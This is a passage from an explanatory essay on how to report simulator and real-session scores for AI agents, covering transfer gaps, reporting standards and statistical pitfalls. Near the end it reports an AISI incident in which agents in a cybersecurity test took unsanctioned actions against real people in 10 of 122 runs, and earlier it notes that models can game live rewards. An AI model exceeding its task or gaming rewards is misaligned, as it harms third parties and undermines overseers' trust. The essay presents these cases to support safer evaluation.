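| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures about its own product without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it doesn't say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. All three improved with real users, which is more direct evidence than any simulator score. But users may also have complained less because the model was faster, so the fall in complaints doesn't prove that it wrote better code.

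The method depends on Cursor's scale. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that progress shows only in large batches, so a company with a few hundred sessions a day could not use it. Users are also exposed to any bad version that passes the tests, and the model can learn to game live rewards too. Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments.

### Which tasks can developers simulate well enough?

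Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *Understanding AI* that the limits on what carries over from simulation explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics faster than other professions. His first example is a robot that the company Figure trained to walk in simulation, which then walked in reality without adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer shifts in the hand, whereas the floor stays still whatever the robot does. A small error in the simulated forces can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

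Lee groups Go, programming and mathematics with walking as tasks that can be simulated well. Go has exact rules, a programming language defines what each program does, and software can check proofs written in the formal language Lean. Most office work involves other people, whose behavior he considers almost impossible to simulate. To train agents for that work, companies have to pay people for demonstrations or deploy a system that doesn't yet work well and let it learn, and both are slower than training in simulation. He therefore doubts that AI agents will take over law, finance or social work in 2027 as they did software engineering in 2026. He doubts this even though the best models now score above 85% on GDPval, a test of office tasks done from documents.

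The distinction is useful, but it is sharper than the evidence supports. Programming is easy to simulate when the goal is to pass a known test, and much harder when the agent has to find out what a user wants. A simulator can also be useful for training even when it is far from accurate. Search was the environment that *Qwen-AgentWorld* imitated worst, and its larger version scored 37.8 out of 100 on it, compared with 68.5 on software engineering. Training with simulated search still carried over, probably because opening a page is a good habit whatever the page contains. Similarly, Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one. Neither result refutes Lee, whose claim is about how soon agents could replace whole professions.

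Recht says nobody can know in advance how faithful a simulation has to be. More detail doesn't always help. He describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. But small differences can also matter, because two systems that respond almost identically in isolation can behave completely differently once a controller reacts to them. A model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and developers usually can't know beforehand which places those are.

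Developers of a small controller can sometimes tell in advance whether its training will carry over to real sessions, by calculating thresholds like those for the ten-step task and the failed test jobs at Mozilla. They can do this only when someone has already listed the states, the moves and what each move can lead to. They can't calculate a threshold when the executor is itself the policy, or when the list omits a failure such as an expired login. They then fall back on the cycle that Recht describes, in which they deploy the policy, see what goes wrong, add it to the simulator and train again, which fixes only failures that have already occurred in real sessions.

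## How should the two scores be reported?

Readers often can't tell from a published score whether the policy was ever run in real sessions, or even what its simulator was for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that reinforcement-learning papers often confuse the two aims, and that the same result can be good for one and bad for the other.

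### Two aims for a simulator

Some researchers want to solve a simulator, which means finding the best policy for it. An engineer might do this with a model of a planned wastewater plant, to judge the design. Others use a simulator as a proxy for a live system, in which an agent has to learn while its mistakes have real costs. They want to know how well the learning method works, like the users of Jiang's "vibe simulators". The two aims permit different methods and call for different scores:

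| | Solving a simulator | Proxy for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Run many copies at once | Yes | No |
| Restart from a chosen state | Yes | No |
| Try the same action several times from the same state | Yes | No |
| Ignore losses from failed trial runs | Yes | No |
| Typical score | Expected return of the best policy found | Average return during learning |

Vandergrift and colleagues illustrate the difference with four small experiments. In one, they trained agents with PPO, a common learning algorithm, for 50 million steps. The agents' performance eventually collapsed, but a saved copy of the best policy kept its high score. Someone solving the simulator can use that copy, but the run is a failure for someone who needs an agent that keeps learning while in use.

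A second experiment compared two ways of scoring an agent during training. The online return counts everything the agent does, including exploratory moves. An evaluation rollout pauses learning and runs the current policy, usually without exploration. Rollouts gave modestly higher scores for both algorithms tested. If an agent learned while dosing chemicals at a water plant, every exploratory dose would affect the plant, so its operator would need the online return.

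The other two experiments changed what the learner could do. PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, was much slower on a simple video game when it had one copy of the game instead of 128. In MountainCar, where a weak car must climb a hill, PPO learned a better policy if some early attempts started near the goal. The policy stayed better after these restarts ended, so researchers who avoid restarts when solving a simulator may get worse policies.

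All four experiments ran entirely in simulators, so they don't measure a transfer gap. Vandergrift and colleagues also set aside the case where developers train a policy in a detailed simulator and then deploy it. In that case, they see no confusion about the simulator's role and treat solving it as one step in a longer process. The developers may well understand this, but a reader who sees only the simulator score can still mistake the first step for the whole process. Vandergrift and colleagues ask researchers to state their aim in a sentence. If a policy is meant for deployment, readers also need its score from real sessions.

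### Which score should come first?

A report should lead with the real-session score, because readers want to know what the policy will do in use. The simulator score should appear beside it, labelled as evidence that the learner solved the training problem. If nobody has run real sessions, the first entry should say "not measured", because leaving it out encourages readers to treat the simulator score as a sign of real-session performance.

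The label for a test with a live executor and simulated customers should state both facts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* likewise concludes that success with a simulated user shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate tests with people.

Wang comes close to this practice. The paper treats the Stackelberg controller's live test as the only confirmatory evidence and lists the controller's effects in actual deployment as unknown.

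No official standard for agents seems to require this yet. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing models under conditions close to actual use, but it doesn't cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents.

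### An example with both scores

Suppose an evaluator runs policies A and B from the ten-step task, where each check loses 0.01 points, in 50 independent real sessions each and gets these invented results:

| | A: never check | B: check all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success in real sessions | 60% (30 of 50; 46% to 72%) | 96% (48 of 50; 87% to 99%) |
| Average score in real sessions | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.72) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.89) |
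| Success in the simulator | 100% | 100% |
| Average score in the simulator (optimum 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Transfer gap in average score | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The simulator scores have none because the simulator is deterministic.

A developer who saw only the simulator's average scores would deploy A, which reaches the optimum, and dismiss B as 10% worse. Simulated success rates wouldn't correct that choice, since both are 100%. In real sessions, B scores 0.26 points higher than A, with an interval of about 0.10 to 0.40.

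If the evaluator had run real sessions only with A, B's first two entries would be "not measured". Readers would still learn that A fails in about 40% of sessions, but not that a better policy was available.

Averaging the two scores would be a mistake because A's average of 0.80 doesn't describe its performance in either setting. The result also depends on how much weight the simulator gets. If the evaluator pooled 1,000 simulated runs with the 50 real sessions, A would score 0.98 and B 0.90, so A would come first again.

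There is a sound way to combine the two kinds of test, though. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran robot policies on matching real and simulated tasks. They used the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the matched tasks

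If the simulator scores a policy 0.40 too high on average, the second term removes that 0.40. The estimate is right on average even with a poor simulator, provided the matched tasks are a random sample of all tasks.

The method saves real tests only if the simulator predicts which tasks will go well. When simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, 60 matched tests and 700 extra simulated ones narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, saving over 25% of the real tests needed to reach that precision without simulation. The saving fell to about 20% when the correlation was 0.59, and to nothing when it was close to zero.

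The method would also not help with policy A. Its simulator gives every session 1.00, so the estimate is 1.00 + (0.60 − 1.00) = 0.60, the same as the real average, and more simulated runs would not make it more precise. Where the method does help, the evaluator should report the result as an estimate of the real-session score and state how many real sessions it is based on.

### What is the simulator score good for?

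A developer can't tell from a low real-session score alone whether the learner failed or the simulator was wrong. If a policy scored 0.70 in the ten-step simulator, the learner would not have solved even the simulated problem, and the developer should look at the training first. Policy A scored 1.00 in the simulator, which leaves nothing to improve in training, so the developer should correct the simulator instead.

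Simulator scores can also expose software errors. No policy can have an expected score above the optimum, so a score of 1.02 in the ten-step task would mean that the reward or the calculated optimum was wrong. If a deterministic policy's score in a deterministic simulator changes after an unrelated edit to the code, the edit has broken something.

Another useful check is to run a scripted policy that ought to succeed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that place objects in containers. In one run, a robot put a can in a basket, and the physics software wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall. The software corrected this by throwing the can out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

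A physics error of this kind occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures on five such tasks. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, which is strong evidence that the policy was not to blame. After the researchers corrected the threshold that caused the false overlaps, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 under the old setting.

Developers can also use simulated runs to reject weak candidates before real sessions, as Nubank did. The evaluator should report how many candidates this step removed.

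### What else should a report state?

A reader needs enough detail to judge both scores and the comparison between them. The report should therefore state:

- The simulator's optimum, how the evaluator computed it, and what the policy could observe. If nobody knows the optimum, as is usual when a language model is the policy, the report should say so and give the best score found.
- Which parts were simulated: the executor, tools, users or costs. If a language model played the user, its name, version and prompt matter too. Seshadri and colleagues recommend giving results for several such models.
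- The measure, which has to be the same in both settings, and the same baselines, such as the executor without a controller or a simple fixed rule. A policy that beats a rule in the simulator may lose to it in real sessions.
- The number of sessions and tasks, how many sessions shared a task or customer, and an interval with its confidence level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, already requires a measure of uncertainty.
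- How many policies the developer compared, and which score selected the winner.
- The versions of the executor, tools and simulator, and the dates of the sessions.
- Every excluded session, with the reason, and any change to the test after it began.
- Who ran the test and their ties to the developer. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, includes such conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures.

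The winner's curse affects real-session scores too. If a developer tests ten policies 50 times each and all have a true success rate of 60%, the best result will average about 71%. If the developer used real sessions to choose the policy, the headline score should therefore come from new sessions.

Developers can also select settings without thinking of it as selection. Vandergrift and colleagues describe the usual way of tuning Rainbow, a game-playing algorithm with 25 settings: researchers try different values, keep the best and ignore the losses from the other trials. When a controller is tuned on live customers, those trials are real sessions too. The report should state how many there were and what losses they caused, even though they don't belong in the final policy's score.

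Excluding runs can change a score more than most improvements to a policy do. On the five container tasks, the robot policy's reported success rate was 83.1%. Excluding every run with a physics error raised it to 98.0%. Zhou and colleagues preferred to replay the recorded actions in those runs while limiting the force of the error, which gave 87.3%. Exclusion gave a much higher figure because excluding runs means assuming that they were no harder than the rest.

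They also give a range that avoids this assumption. The rate is 75.8% if every affected run counts as a failure and 98.5% if every one counts as a success. An evaluator can do the same for real sessions. Suppose policy A originally had 55 sessions, and the evaluator excluded five because a tool was down, leaving 50. A's success rate would then be 55% if all five counted as failures and 64% if all five counted as successes. The evaluator could also reasonably count the five sessions as they ended, because tool failures are part of real use and may be what the simulator left out.

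### Are real sessions too expensive?

Agent tests are expensive, so researchers often report little about how uncertain their results are. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), several influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, give success rates without confidence intervals. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many benchmarks report a single run per agent. Even when a test is small and its confidence interval is wide, reporting the interval is more useful than giving a precise-looking number alone.

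Large gaps can be detected with few real sessions. If A succeeded in six of ten, the 95% interval would run from 31% to 83%, which excludes the simulator's prediction of 100%. About 32 sessions with each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting B's lead of 0.26 points. If the lead were only 0.02 and the results varied as much, the same chance would require about 5,500 sessions with each policy.

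*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives similar advice for agent benchmarks. Detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36, while a single run may be enough to detect ten. Developers with a small budget should therefore use real sessions to look for differences large enough to change their choice, and say that they can't distinguish nearly equal policies.

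Checking once that a simulator is realistic can find some faults, but it can't replace the real-session score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three existing methods for evaluating simulated users detected the change.

### Can anyone repeat them?

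Real sessions are hard to repeat exactly because customers, websites and executors change, so simulated runs are better for finding which line of code caused a failure. But a score isn't relevant just because it can be repeated exactly, since policy A would score 1.00 in its simulator every time.

Evaluators can repeat the procedure with new sessions, but they should expect the result to vary. If policy A's true success rate stayed at 60%, two tests of 50 sessions each could differ by 19 points. A randomized comparison of policies A and B should run both during the same period, so that any change over time affects both.

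Good records make it easier to explain why a result changed. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging all tool inputs and outputs and disclosing retries and human help. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes publishing the exact versions of the environment and tasks, logs detailed enough to trace each failure, and the conditions the test covered. Private customer data may have to stay out of the public version.

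The date matters because a real-session score applies only to the system that was tested. After an update to the executor, the new system's entry should read "not measured" until someone tests it.

### What if a real session could do harm?

This is the most serious objection, and it is decisive for some policies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met the problem in July 2026 while testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents worked on simulated networks but had live internet access so that the test would show their real capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

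AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases this depended on people noticing the danger. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the instructions were faulty, so the figure of 10 in 122 isn't an estimate for ordinary use. It does show that evaluators can't assume an agent will stay within the task.

AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and it recommends limiting in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its instructions. A developer of a customer-service policy could apply the same ideas by starting in shadow mode, then giving the policy a small share of live sessions, with a low limit on refunds and a person approving anything irreversible. The developer should also decide beforehand which events will stop the test.

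These precautions change what the score means. If a person blocks a wrong refund in three of 50 sessions, all 50 may end well, but the policy would have failed in three of them on its own. The evaluator should report the result as the score of the policy with human approval and state how often the person stepped in.

A small live test also provides little information about rare harms. If nothing goes wrong in 50 independent sessions, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Simulated tests can present dangerous situations far more often than they occur in use, and can reveal that a policy handles them badly before anyone is at risk. When even one failure would be unacceptable, the evaluator shouldn't run the real session, and the report should give the simulated result and mark the real-session score "not measured".
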